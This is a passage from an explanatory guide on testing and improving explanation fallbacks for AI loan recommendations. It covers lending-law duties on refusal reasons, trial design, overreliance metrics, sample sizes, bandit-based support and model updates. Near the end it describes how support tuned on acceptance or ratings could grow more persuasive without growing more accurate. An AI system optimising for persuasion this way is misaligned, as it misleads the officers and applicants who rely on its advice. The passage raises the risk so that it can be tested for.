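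But the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed part, and it's unclear whether an applicant can use a right tied to that definition before it applies. Another amended provision exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Parliament and the Council set a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private lender that keeps its existing model unchanged could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't bind it even in 2028. The lender would be unwise to base a fallback on that argument, because its next major redesign would end the exemption, and EU data protection law already gives people rights to information about automated decisions.

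In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason because the applicant might not see its relevance. A filter that removes implausible reasons is therefore dangerous if the refusal letter uses its output, because if the branch was a main reason for the refusal, replacing it with a more sensible one would make the letter false.

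The commentary also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. The reasons for a refusal must come from the score if the score led to it, or from the officer's assessment if the application passed scoring and she then refused it. So when the fallback withholds the whole output and the officer decides from the documents, she can give her own reasons, as long as she wrote them down at the time. When the fallback hides only the explanation and she follows the recommendation, the lender still has to find out why the model recommended refusal. If the lender can't produce an explanation that passes its own checks, it shouldn't send the refusal until somebody has decided the case again without the model.

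## Measuring whether users decide better

Most of the evidence for the fallback comes from other tasks and other users, so the lender has to test it on its own officers. The standard test is a randomised trial, which randomly assigns each application to one version of the system.

### Setting up the comparison

The trial needs at least three versions, or *arms*. Officers see the recommendation with its usual explanation in the first, the fallback in the second, and the recommendation alone in the third. Comparing the first and third arms shows whether the explanation helps. A fourth arm with no AI is worth including if the lender has the resources, because officers might decide better with the fallback than with explanations but still worse than they would unaided.

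The detector should run silently in every arm, with a log of the cases it flags or would have flagged, so that the lender can compare flagged cases across arms. If the fallback applies to 250 applications in 1,000, officers see the same screen for the other 750 as they would in the explanation arm, and including those cases dilutes any difference. The lender should compare the unflagged cases separately, since officers may trust an explanation more when it carries no warning.

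The lender can randomise applications or officers. If it randomises applications, every officer works with every version, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But a warning about the branch on Monday could make an officer suspicious of it all week, even in cases without a warning. Randomising officers avoids most of this *spillover*, but the trial then needs many more officers.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly selected the hearings in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. They analysed only first arrests, to make spillover less likely. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but left the error rate unchanged. Measuring only agreement would have shown that the algorithm influenced the judge, but not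 whether the decisions improved.

Only 15% of the lender's recommendations are wrong, so overreliance takes a long time to measure. The lender can shorten the trial by replaying old applications and including more of the model's errors. It then has to weight the results back to the real error rate:

accuracy = 0.85 × (1 − underreliance rate) + 0.15 × (1 − overreliance rate)

This correction works only if officers behave the same way when errors are more common. If half of the recommendations are wrong, officers will probably notice and become more careful than they would be at work.

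### What to measure

Suppose the lender gives 1,000 comparable applications to each of two arms.

| | Explanation shown | Recommendation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 765 of 850 | 731 of 850 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 90 of 150 | 72 of 150 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 14% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 48% |
| Correct decisions | 82.5% | 80.9% |

Because every decision is yes or no, an officer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. Explanations seem to help, since officers make 765 + 60 = 825 correct decisions with them and 731 + 78 = 809 without them.

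Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs three times as much as rejecting a right one, the totals are:

with explanations: (3 × 90) + 85 = 355

recommendation alone: (3 × 72) + 119 = 335

Explanations led to 18 more accepted errors and 34 fewer wrong rejections, so the ranking reverses when an accepted error is about 1.9 times (34 ÷ 18) as bad as a wrong rejection. Below that ratio, explanations are the better choice. If people at the lender disagree about the exact ratio but agree that it is above two, they can still decide against explanations. Ben-Michael and colleagues test which ratios the data can rule out for each system and leave the rest undecided.

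The ratio has to reflect what happens to the applicant. Three to one makes sense if most of the model's errors are approvals of people who default, and if users who wrongly reject its advice mostly turn away people who would have repaid. But accepting a wrong refusal also turns away a good borrower, so it should cost the same as rejecting a correct approval. A lender whose model makes both kinds of error should therefore assign costs to bad loans and lost borrowers rather than to accepting or rejecting the model's advice.

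The trial has to record the rates of both overreliance and underreliance. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Measuring only overreliance would have made this look like a success.

The lender should also ask officers how confident they are in each decision and compare their answers with how often they are right. If they report 90% confidence on average and get 82.5% of decisions right, they are overconfident by 7.5 percentage points. This comparison is worth making separately at each level of confidence, because overconfidence in some cases can offset underconfidence in others. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged but makes officers more confident in their mistakes still does harm, because they will send fewer of those cases for review.

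Time is simpler to record, as long as the lender counts both the officer's time and the reviewer's. Two extra minutes per application add up to about 33 hours per 1,000 applications. The lender can add the cost of those hours to the cost of the errors.

### What counts as appropriate reliance

The 60% in the table is only one of several quantities that researchers call overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views:

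- The *traditional* view, used in ten of the studies, compares the final decision with the advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, whatever the user thought beforehand.
- The *appropriateness* view, also used in ten, considers only cases where the user first disagreed with the AI and one of them was right. Its measures are how often users switch to right advice and how often they resist wrong advice.
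- The *dominance* view, used in two, asks whether the AI's influence left the user's decision better or worse.

Supporters of the appropriateness view argue that an officer who would have made the same mistake alone hasn't relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise states that nobody can infer reliance when the user's first judgement already matches the advice.

The figures depend heavily on the definition. Suppose officers in the explanation arm record a decision before seeing the recommendation, and 800 of these 1,000 first decisions are right. They disagree with the model in 250 cases, of which the model is right in 150 and the officers in 100. After seeing the recommendation, they switch to the model's answer in 65 of the 150 cases where it is right and 40 of the 100 where it is wrong. They also keep the 50 wrong answers they shared with the model, so they accept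 90 of its errors in total.

| What the rate divides | Calculation | "Overreliance" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted errors by all wrong recommendations | 90 ÷ 150 | 60% |
| Harmful switches by wrong recommendations the officer first disagreed with | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Harmful switches by all initial disagreements | 40 ÷ 250 | 16% |
| Harmful switches by all first decisions that were right | 40 ÷ 800 | 5% |

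All four figures describe the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance in their appendix with the formula that gives 16%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an overreliance rate of 1.7% in a question-answering experiment, measured against all the times people were right at first, as in the bottom row. That low rate doesn't show that its participants resisted errors better than the loan officers did. The rate rose above 10% when the AI systems in the experiment agreed on a wrong answer.

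For the lender, the traditional rate is the most useful because it counts the errors that reach applicants. The rate alone can't show what caused them, but the lender can find out by comparing the trial's arms, without knowing what each officer thought first. If officers accept 60% of wrong recommendations with explanations and 48% without, the explanations caused the 12-point difference, apart from any variation due to chance.

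Asking people to decide before they see the advice can also distort the result, because deciding first is itself a way to reduce overreliance. Twenty of the 22 studies did this. If officers normally see the recommendation straight away, an experiment that makes them decide first is testing a different system from the one they use.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. If only accuracy matters, the officers would do better to accept more recommendations, even though they already accept 60% of the wrong ones, which looks like overreliance. They get 82.5% of decisions right, and accepting every recommendation would have given them 85%.

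Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. In the example, officers follow the model in 105 of the 250 disagreements, or 42%. The calculation compares them with an ideal decision-maker:

1. Someone who always sided with whichever of the two was right would make 950 correct decisions.
2. Someone with the same perfect judgement who could follow the model in only 105 disagreements would make 905.
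3. The officers make 825.

Users therefore lose 45 correct decisions by following the model too rarely (*reliance loss*) and 80 by following it in the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*). The upper limit of 950 is unreachable in practice because the file often doesn't show whether the user or the model is right. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases.

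Gagan Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to improve answers to law-school admission questions in their 2021 experiment because people relied on the AI too much. A reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this made their results only slightly worse. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions. If the same is true of loan officers, a warning that makes them more cautious about every recommendation will achieve little, and the fallback has to help them tell which ones to doubt.

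The reanalysis also shows how an experiment can be poorly suited to testing explanations. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgement. No explanation could have made the participants and the AI together much better than the AI alone.

### When the lender can't see the right answer

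The calculations so far assume that the lender knows which recommendations were right, but in a live trial it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the *selective labels problem*, and show that randomisation solves part of it. Suppose each arm receives 1,000 applicants:

| | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
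| Explanation | 640 | 60 | 300 |
| Fallback | 630 | 50 | 320 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but random assignment should give both arms about the same number of good borrowers. Officers with the fallback approved ten fewer good borrowers, so they must have refused about ten more. They also made ten fewer bad loans, so the total number of mistakes is about the same in both arms. If a bad loan costs three times as much as a lost borrower, the fallback saves about 20 times the cost of a lost borrower.

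This works only if the version of the system affects repayment through the decision alone. If an officer passed a warning on to the applicant, for example, the applicant might manage the loan differently. The method also can't measure overreliance rates, because the lender still doesn't know which refusals were mistakes. The lender needs old applications with known outcomes to measure those rates, and these include only people it once approved. A replay of old cases and a live trial therefore have different gaps, so the lender has good reason to run both.

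### How many cases the trial needs

A trial has 80% *power* if it would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. For two rates p and q, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of observations per arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

For overreliance of 60% against 48%, this gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.0144, or about 270. These have to be wrong recommendations, and at a 15% error rate it takes 1,800 applications to produce them. Other comparisons need more:

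| Difference to detect | Applications per arm |
|---|---|
| Overreliance, 60% against 48% | 1,800 |
| The same difference among flagged cases only | 5,000 |
| Accuracy, 82.5% against 80.9% | 9,200 |
| Cost per 1,000 applications, 355 against 335 | 28,000 |

Measuring the effect on flagged cases takes 5,000 applications because only 54 in every 1,000 have a wrong recommendation that carries a flag. As the bottom row shows, a trial with 1,800 applications per arm could establish that explanations increase overreliance but probably couldn't establish which version costs less. The lender should choose its main measure before the trial starts so that it can't later pick whichever of the six favours the version it wanted.

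Underreliance is easier to measure, since 1,800 applications include 1,530 correct recommendations. If officers reject about 10% of these, the trial would estimate the difference between arms to within about two percentage points. That helps a lender show that its fallback doesn't make officers reject much more good advice. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show this, because a small trial can easily miss a real one. The lender has to decide in advance the largest increase it would tolerate and then rule out anything bigger, as Baer and colleagues did in their heatmap experiment.

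All of these numbers assume that decisions are independent. They aren't if the same officer makes many of them, because some officers accept nearly everything and others almost nothing. When the lender randomises officers, it has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of relevant decisions per officer and r is the correlation between two decisions by the same officer. An officer who handles 100 applications sees about 15 wrong recommendations. If r is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.4, and the trial needs about 650 wrong recommendations per arm instead of 270. That means 4,300 applications and 43 officers.

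Giving each officer more applications helps only up to a point. With r at 0.1, a study with 27 or fewer officers in each arm would never reach 80% power, however many cases they decided. *Power contours* (2019) explains the same limit for psychology experiments, where power depends on the number of people and the number of trials each completes. Extra trials measure each person more precisely but don't reduce the differences between people.

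A lender with ten officers should therefore randomise applications and accept some risk of spillover. Each officer is then compared with herself, although the result may not apply to officers who weren't in the trial. The analysis still has to allow for differences between officers, usually with a *mixed-effects model*, which gives each officer her own baseline.

A small pilot can supply the missing values. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted such a model to data from 57 people, used it to simulate experiments with 100 to 500 participants, and found that 300 would give more than 80% power. This takes little effort, and a study that skips it may be too small to detect the effect it is looking for. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) concluded that many experiments in which people rated language systems had this problem.

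### Why ratings and substitute tasks mislead

A questionnaire would take far less work than a trial with 1,800 applications per arm, but people can prefer one type of explanation and decide better with another. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed this using photos of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

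In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about a meal's fat content. This is a *proxy task*, a substitute for the decision that matters. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with both recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Correct | 64% | 64% |
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
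| **Judging the meal** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |

The people judging meals trusted the ingredient lists more, and most preferred them and found them more helpful. But they accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations with those lists, compared with 37% when they saw similar meals. A designer who followed their ratings would have chosen the version that led people to accept more errors. She would not have discovered this from the proxy task either, because it showed no difference in performance. The group was small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

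They suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation because they can't answer without it, whereas someone making a real decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. Baer and colleagues also used a proxy task, so their finding that explanations had lost most of their usefulness by the time correctness fell to 70% may not hold for real decisions. Baer and colleagues defend the task as a minimum requirement because explanations that can't help people predict a simple AI are unlikely to help them decide. This seems reasonable for ruling out bad explainers, but it can't show that the remaining ones are good.

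Asking more questions doesn't make a questionnaire more valid. The five ratings in Baer and colleagues' experiment were a poor guide to understanding, yet they correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) because they all measured much the same impression. Raees and Papangelis point out a further problem with stated trust, which is that a user may trust a system simply because it agrees with her, or distrust one that she has to use anyway. Ratings are still worth collecting alongside the decisions, because the lender can use them to learn whether officers find a warning confusing or want to switch it off.

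Participants can also stand in for the intended users. They were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Such experiments are useful for ruling out poor designs before loan officers spend time on them.

Even watching real officers at work can change what they do. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them. If a lender tests its fallback by having officers talk through a few cases, the officers will probably read more carefully than they would on an ordinary working day.

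## Updating the fallback from results

A trial shows how well a fallback worked with one group of officers, one set of applicants and one version of the model. All of these change, and the lender will have guessed some of the settings in its first version. The lender can use results to improve the detector that scores explanations, the threshold for withholding them, the wording of the warning and the choice of alternative support. Each needs its own measure, because a fall in overall accuracy doesn't show whether the detector is missing bad explanations or officers are ignoring correct warnings.

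### What to change, and when to change it back

The table gives a starting point for the lender. The intervals are judgements based on how quickly results arrive, and nobody has tested them.

| Part | Measure | Review | Change it back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Bad explanations caught and good ones flagged, in a labelled sample | Monthly, and after any change to the model or explainer | The new version catches fewer bad explanations with the same number of flags |
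| Threshold | Cost of errors and staff time per 1,000 applications | Quarterly | Cost rises by more than an agreed margin, or the review queue passes its limit |
| Warning | Overreliance and underreliance in flagged cases | After each trial on old applications | Officers reject more right recommendations than the agreed margin allows |
| Support | Cost of errors in flagged cases, by type of failure | Twice a year | The new support does worse than the old by more than an agreed margin |

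The margins matter because small samples vary a lot. Suppose reviewers check 50 flagged explanations a month and confirm 28 as bad in March but only 22 in April, after an update. The fall from 56% to 44% could easily be due to chance. A lender that went back to the old version after any fall would undo nearly half of its harmless updates.

Comparing two versions of the detector takes less work than comparing two warnings, because the new detector can run silently beside the old one. If they disagree on 60 explanations in 1,000, reviewers need to label only those 60 to find out which version is better. A warning needs a trial because it has no effect until users see it.

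The lender should change one part at a time, partly because the parts depend on each other. The warning drafted earlier includes the claim that the recommendation is right "in about four out of five flagged cases". A new detector flags different cases, which can make that claim false. The threshold also has to change when the lender learns more about how much harm the fallback prevents. With the costs used earlier, the threshold was 25% for a fallback that prevents all the harm. If a trial shows that the fallback prevents only 60% of the harm, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ (0.6 × 20), or about 42%.

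Changing back is possible only if the old version still exists. A lender that rents a language model may lose access when the supplier retires the model, so the lender should test the fallback on the replacement before switching.

### Learning which support works

A lender could also let software choose the support and learn from each result. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that does this for each user separately. It uses a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options using what it knows about the case, and sees only the result of the option it chose. Modiste starts with no information about the user and assumes a 50% error rate under every form of support. It then repeats these steps:

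1. A new case arrives.
2. Modiste estimates how likely this user is to get it wrong under each form of support, based on her earlier decisions in similar cases.
3. It chooses the support with the lowest estimate, with some allowance for trying options it knows little about.
4. The user makes her decision.
5. Modiste records whether she was right and updates its estimates.

The allowance in the third step is called *exploration*. Without it, two unlucky results could permanently rule out a good option. One version of Modiste fits a linear model of the user's errors and subtracts from each estimate a bonus that shrinks as results from similar cases accumulate. The other version uses the eight most similar earlier cases, and it chose support at random for the first 25 cases and for about one in ten after that.

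A simpler rule illustrates the bonus. It subtracts k ÷ √n from each option's error rate, where n is the number of times the user has had that support and k sets how strongly the rule favors less-used options. It then picks the option with the lowest result.

| Support | Wrong decisions so far | Error rate | Adjusted, k = 0.3 | Adjusted, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.269 | −0.049 |
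| Recommendation alone | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.019 | −0.299 |
| No help | 1 of 2 | 0.500 | 0.288 | −0.349 |

At k = 0.3, the rule picks the recommendation alone, which has the best record. At k = 1.2, it tries giving the officer no help, because two unaided decisions are little evidence of how well she does on her own. If she gets the next case wrong, her adjusted figure for no help rises to −0.026 and the rule returns to the recommendation alone. If she gets it right, the figure falls to −0.360 and the rule tries no help again.

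### What the trials of Modiste found

Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people on two tasks. In the first, 30 people identified animals in 100 pictures, most of them deliberately blurred. A simulated model was right about deer and cats and always wrong about the other animals. A summary of other people's answers was useful only for horses and frogs. Birds were clear enough to recognise without help. Modiste did clearly better than any fixed form of support. In the last ten pictures, users of the similar-cases version made significantly fewer errors than people in every other group, including one whose support followed a majority vote of policies learned from earlier users. But each group had only five people, and the researchers had designed the task so that no single form of support would work for every picture.

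The second task was closer to ordinary use. Fifty people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from an early OpenAI language model. The model was right on 87% to 91% of the questions in three subjects but only 29% in mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy. Modiste's users did better than people without help, but on average no better than people who always saw the model's answers. Modiste did learn to hide the mathematics answers from many people who were good at the subject. A current model would get nearly all of those questions right, so there would be even less to gain from hiding its answers.

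Bhatt and colleagues had seen the same pattern in simulations. Personalised support helped when the best form of support varied by type of case, but gave no significant advantage when one form was best for all of them.

Personalising also requires more cases. If ten loan officers share the 250 flagged applications in every 1,000 equally, each sees 25, the number that Modiste's second version assigned at random before it began to choose. The lender would therefore get through 1,000 applications before the system had learned anything it could use. Pooling the officers' results would end this stage after 25 flagged cases in total, but it would treat the officers as alike.

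### A live system in schools

That drawback may be small. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an online science tutor that chooses what to show students after a wrong answer. The options include hints, explanatory paragraphs and definitions, all written by experts. The system first showed them at random, then learned which worked best on average for each question. In a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions, the learned choices led to significantly better results than random ones. The test doesn't show how the system would compare with a teacher's own choice of hint.

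The researchers then analysed whether tailoring the choice to each student would improve on this, and found that the gains may often be too small to matter. Tailoring can help only if the best option differs between people. For example, an explanation that improves new officers' decisions by ten points and experienced officers' by two should go to both groups, even though its effect varies.

Expert judgement did not reliably predict what would help. On one question about proteins in cell membranes, 31% of students got the second attempt right with no help. A paragraph of background raised this to 77% and one hint to 69%, but a second hint and a list of definitions each lowered it to about 26%, although both contained relevant information. A lender should therefore keep "nothing extra" among the options it tests, even when the support looks obviously useful.

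The tutor had hundreds of results for many of its options. Schmucker and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 experiment that averaged 6.5 results per option, where a learning algorithm did only slightly better than random choice. A lender will usually be closer to the second case, so it should compare two or three forms of support instead of a dozen.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses a bandit for a different choice, how tightly to limit the actions a person can take. In the study, 1,600 participants played a game about containing wildfires. A yes-or-no loan decision leaves nothing to narrow, but the method could limit the range of loan sizes or terms an officer can offer. Some other adaptive systems are at an earlier stage. For example, the assistant in Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), *More Than Irrational*, adjusts to a user's memory limits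 but has so far helped only simulated users.

### When experimenting is unacceptable

Every exploratory choice affects a real person's decision. When the rule above tries giving no help at k = 1.2 to collect more data, an applicant may be refused a loan as a result, and she gets no benefit from what the algorithm learns.

This seems defensible when the lender has no good reason to think one option is worse than another, as with two wordings of an accurate warning. It is not defensible to show officers an attribution that has failed its checks, or a recommendation based on the applicant's branch, as an experiment. The lender also can't experiment with withholding true reasons from refused applicants, because the law requires lenders to give them. Nor is experimenting defensible where a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm, as in emergency medicine.

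Officers can work through old applications with known outcomes, using randomly chosen support, without affecting any applicant. The system can then use the results to rule out poor options before it handles live cases. Any further exploration should be limited to the options that did about equally well, with a cap on how often it happens.

### Learning from records already collected

*Offline reinforcement learning* also avoids live experiments after the initial data collection. It uses a fixed set of past decisions to learn a rule for choosing support, and can account for later effects as well as the immediate result. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used it with two goals, making people more accurate and teaching them the task.

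Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The support was a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or nothing. In the first stage, 142 people received these more or less at random, and also answered test questions without help. The algorithm then estimated the value of each form of support in 64 situations, defined by the kind of question, what the person knew, whether they enjoyed effortful thinking, and whether the AI was right. It scored each result as

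reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

With λ = 0 only immediate accuracy counts, and with λ = 1 only learning does.

Two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the resulting rules. In both, people were more accurate with the rule for accuracy than when they always received recommendations and explanations. In the first, people who enjoyed effortful thinking reached 75% with this rule, compared with 71% for the AI alone. In the second, the other group beat the AI instead, by 77% to 73%. People learned more with the rule for learning than with the rule for accuracy in only one group, in the first experiment, and the second experiment did not replicate this result.

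The accuracy gains depended on information that no live system has. Buçinca and colleagues gave the algorithm data on whether the AI was right on each question, and it learned to withhold help when the AI was wrong. They acknowledge that having this data is unrealistic. A lender that knew which recommendations were wrong could correct them. But the lender has only flags that mark 54 of the 150 wrong recommendations and 196 right ones, so it should expect a much smaller gain, if any.

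The experiments are more informative about individual forms of support. When help was available on request, people who disliked effortful thinking asked for it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so it gave them little support. In the second experiment, the same group learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. This qualifies the case for hiding the recommendation and showing only the explanation, which rested on experiments where the AI was always right.

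### Late outcomes

Modiste requires immediate feedback on whether the user was right. A borrower can take a year or more to default. With a year's delay, a lender that receives 1,000 applications a month will have handled 12,000 before the first full set of results arrives. Under these conditions, an algorithm that updates after every case has no advantage over an ordinary trial.

The lender could use an earlier sign, such as a payment missed in the first three months. Results from the school tutor give some support for this. Schmucker and colleagues could detect differences between types of help on 70.5% of questions when they measured the student's next attempt, but on only about 11% when they measured performance over the whole session. Later results depend on many other things, which hide the effect of one hint. For the average question, choosing the help that did best on the next attempt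 was also the most effective way to improve later results.

But the two can conflict. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the type of help on 178 biology questions where the type detectably affected students' estimated ability at the end of the session.

| Help chosen for | Second attempts correct | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The next attempt | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Ability at the end | 60.6% | 0.332 |
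| A weighted mix of the two | 63.7% | 0.332 |

*Estimates from past data. Random help gave 50.1% and 0.146.*

The mix kept the whole gain in ability and about half of the extra second-attempt success, although the ability estimates are imprecise. A lender could likewise combine early missed payments with eventual defaults and change the weights as later results come in.

### Outcomes only for approved applicants

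A system that learns only from loan defaults can come to favour support that leads officers to refuse more applicants. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two forms of support. With the first, officers approve 700 and 60 default, a rate of 8.6%. With the second, they approve 400 and 20 default, a rate of 5.0%. An algorithm that minimises the default rate will choose the second.

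Because the lender assigned applicants at random, it can also compare the good borrowers in each group, as in the last section. The first group contains 640 approved applicants who repaid and the second only 380, so officers with the second support turned away about 260 more good borrowers to avoid 40 bad loans. At the same three-to-one cost ratio as before, each group's score is

score = loans repaid − 3 × loans defaulted

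This gives 460 for the first form of support and 320 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

The calculation stops working once the system chooses support according to the case, because one form of support may then go to the easier applicants. The lender has to record the probability of each choice and weight the results by its inverse. An application that had a 10% chance of receiving no help, and received none, counts ten times. If the system always helps a certain type of applicant, no weighting can show how well they would have done without help. The system therefore has to keep making some choices at random, on live cases or old ones.

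### When the cases or the model change

Modiste assumes that cases keep coming from the same source. But a recession or a new advertising campaign can change who applies, making old results misleading. Suppose officers made errors in 10% of their last 400 decisions with one form of support, and the error rate then jumps to 30%. After 50 more decisions, the error rate over the whole record is only 12%. The rate for the latest 50 is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A lender that averages only recent decisions will react quickly to real changes, but also to some random variation.

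Explanations give an earlier signal than outcomes, because the detector scores each explanation as it appears. If it normally flags 250 in 1,000, chance alone will rarely take the count below 209 or above 291. A count outside that range is a reason to look for a cause. To narrow the search, the lender can keep a few hundred old applications and rerun them each month with a fixed random seed. If the old applications still get the same recommendations and explanations, the mix of applicants has probably changed. If the results differ, somebody has altered the model or the explainer, perhaps a supplier who didn't announce it.

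The detector may be missing a new kind of bad explanation even if the number of flags is steady, so reviewers should also label a random sample of the explanations it let through. In the loan example, 8% of these are normally bad. If 16 or more in a sample of 100 are bad, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the rate were still 8%, the detector needs retraining. The log of listed features can also reveal changes in the model, if it covers every explanation and not only the withheld ones. If the branch is listed first in 4% of explanations instead of the usual 1%, the model may have started to rely on it, even if every explanation is faithful and passes the checks.

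### How users react to changed explanations

A new model can give the same recommendation for different reasons. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested how people respond to this. Participants made 15 decisions with one model, were told that it had been updated, and made 15 more. Everyone saw the same recommendations in the second half, but the two features listed as reasons matched the old model's closely, partly or hardly at all, depending on the participant. One experiment was about poisonous mushrooms and the other about loan defaults.

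People noticed when the reasons changed, but there was no reliable sign that this affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, their stated trust and satisfaction did change, depending on whether the new reasons fitted what they already believed, for instance when credit score and income replaced the applicant's home state and the month she opened her first account. Among the 98 people in the mushroom experiment who had understood the first model best, those who saw more change in the reasons tended to think the new model was more accurate, even though nobody had told them whether any of the predictions were right.

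So a rise in officers' satisfaction after an update may mean only that the reasons look more familiar. The lender should tell officers what has changed, in a note such as:

> From Monday, the model will use two years of payment history instead of one. Some refusals will list missed payments that earlier explanations left out. We have not yet measured whether the new recommendations are more accurate.

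Changes in the recommendations are more dangerous. Wang and Yin cite an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people made worse decisions when an updated model failed on cases the old one had handled correctly. In an invented example, the loan model makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases, and officers accept 60% of them, or 90. An update fixes 60 of the errors and introduces 50 new ones, which raises the model's accuracy from 85% to 86%. Officers still accept 60% of the remaining old errors, but they don't know the new weak spots and accept 90% of the new errors, so they now accept 99 errors in total.

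| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 765 of 850 | 774 of 860 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 90 of 150 | 99 of 140 |
| Correct decisions | 825 | 815 |

The new model is better, but officers make worse decisions with it. Before switching, the lender can run both models on old applications, list the cases that only the new one gets wrong, and show officers some examples.

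### Feedback that rewards persuasion

The easiest feedback to collect is whether officers accept the recommendation and how they rate the explanation. Updates based on either can make the fallback worse. In the last section's example, explanations raised accepted recommendations from 803 to 855 in 1,000. A system designed to raise acceptance would keep the explanations, even though 18 of the extra acceptances were errors.

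Ratings have a similar problem. In the first of the 2024 experiments on exercise choices, people who trusted the AI more also tended to accept more of its mistakes, although the link was weak in one of the two groups. This is only a correlation, and trusting people may accept more of everything. But a system that selects explanations for the trust they produce cannot distinguish justified from unjustified trust. If it updates every week, it can become steadily more persuasive without anyone intending it.

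The lender can test for this by mixing old applications whose recommendations are known to be wrong into officers' work. If ratings improve after an update and officers accept more of these wrong recommendations, the explanations have become more convincing without becoming more useful. Once the update is live, at 30 such applications a month, it would take about nine months to collect the 270 needed to detect a 12-point change reliably. It is better to have officers review several hundred old applications before the release, half with the old explanations and half with the new.
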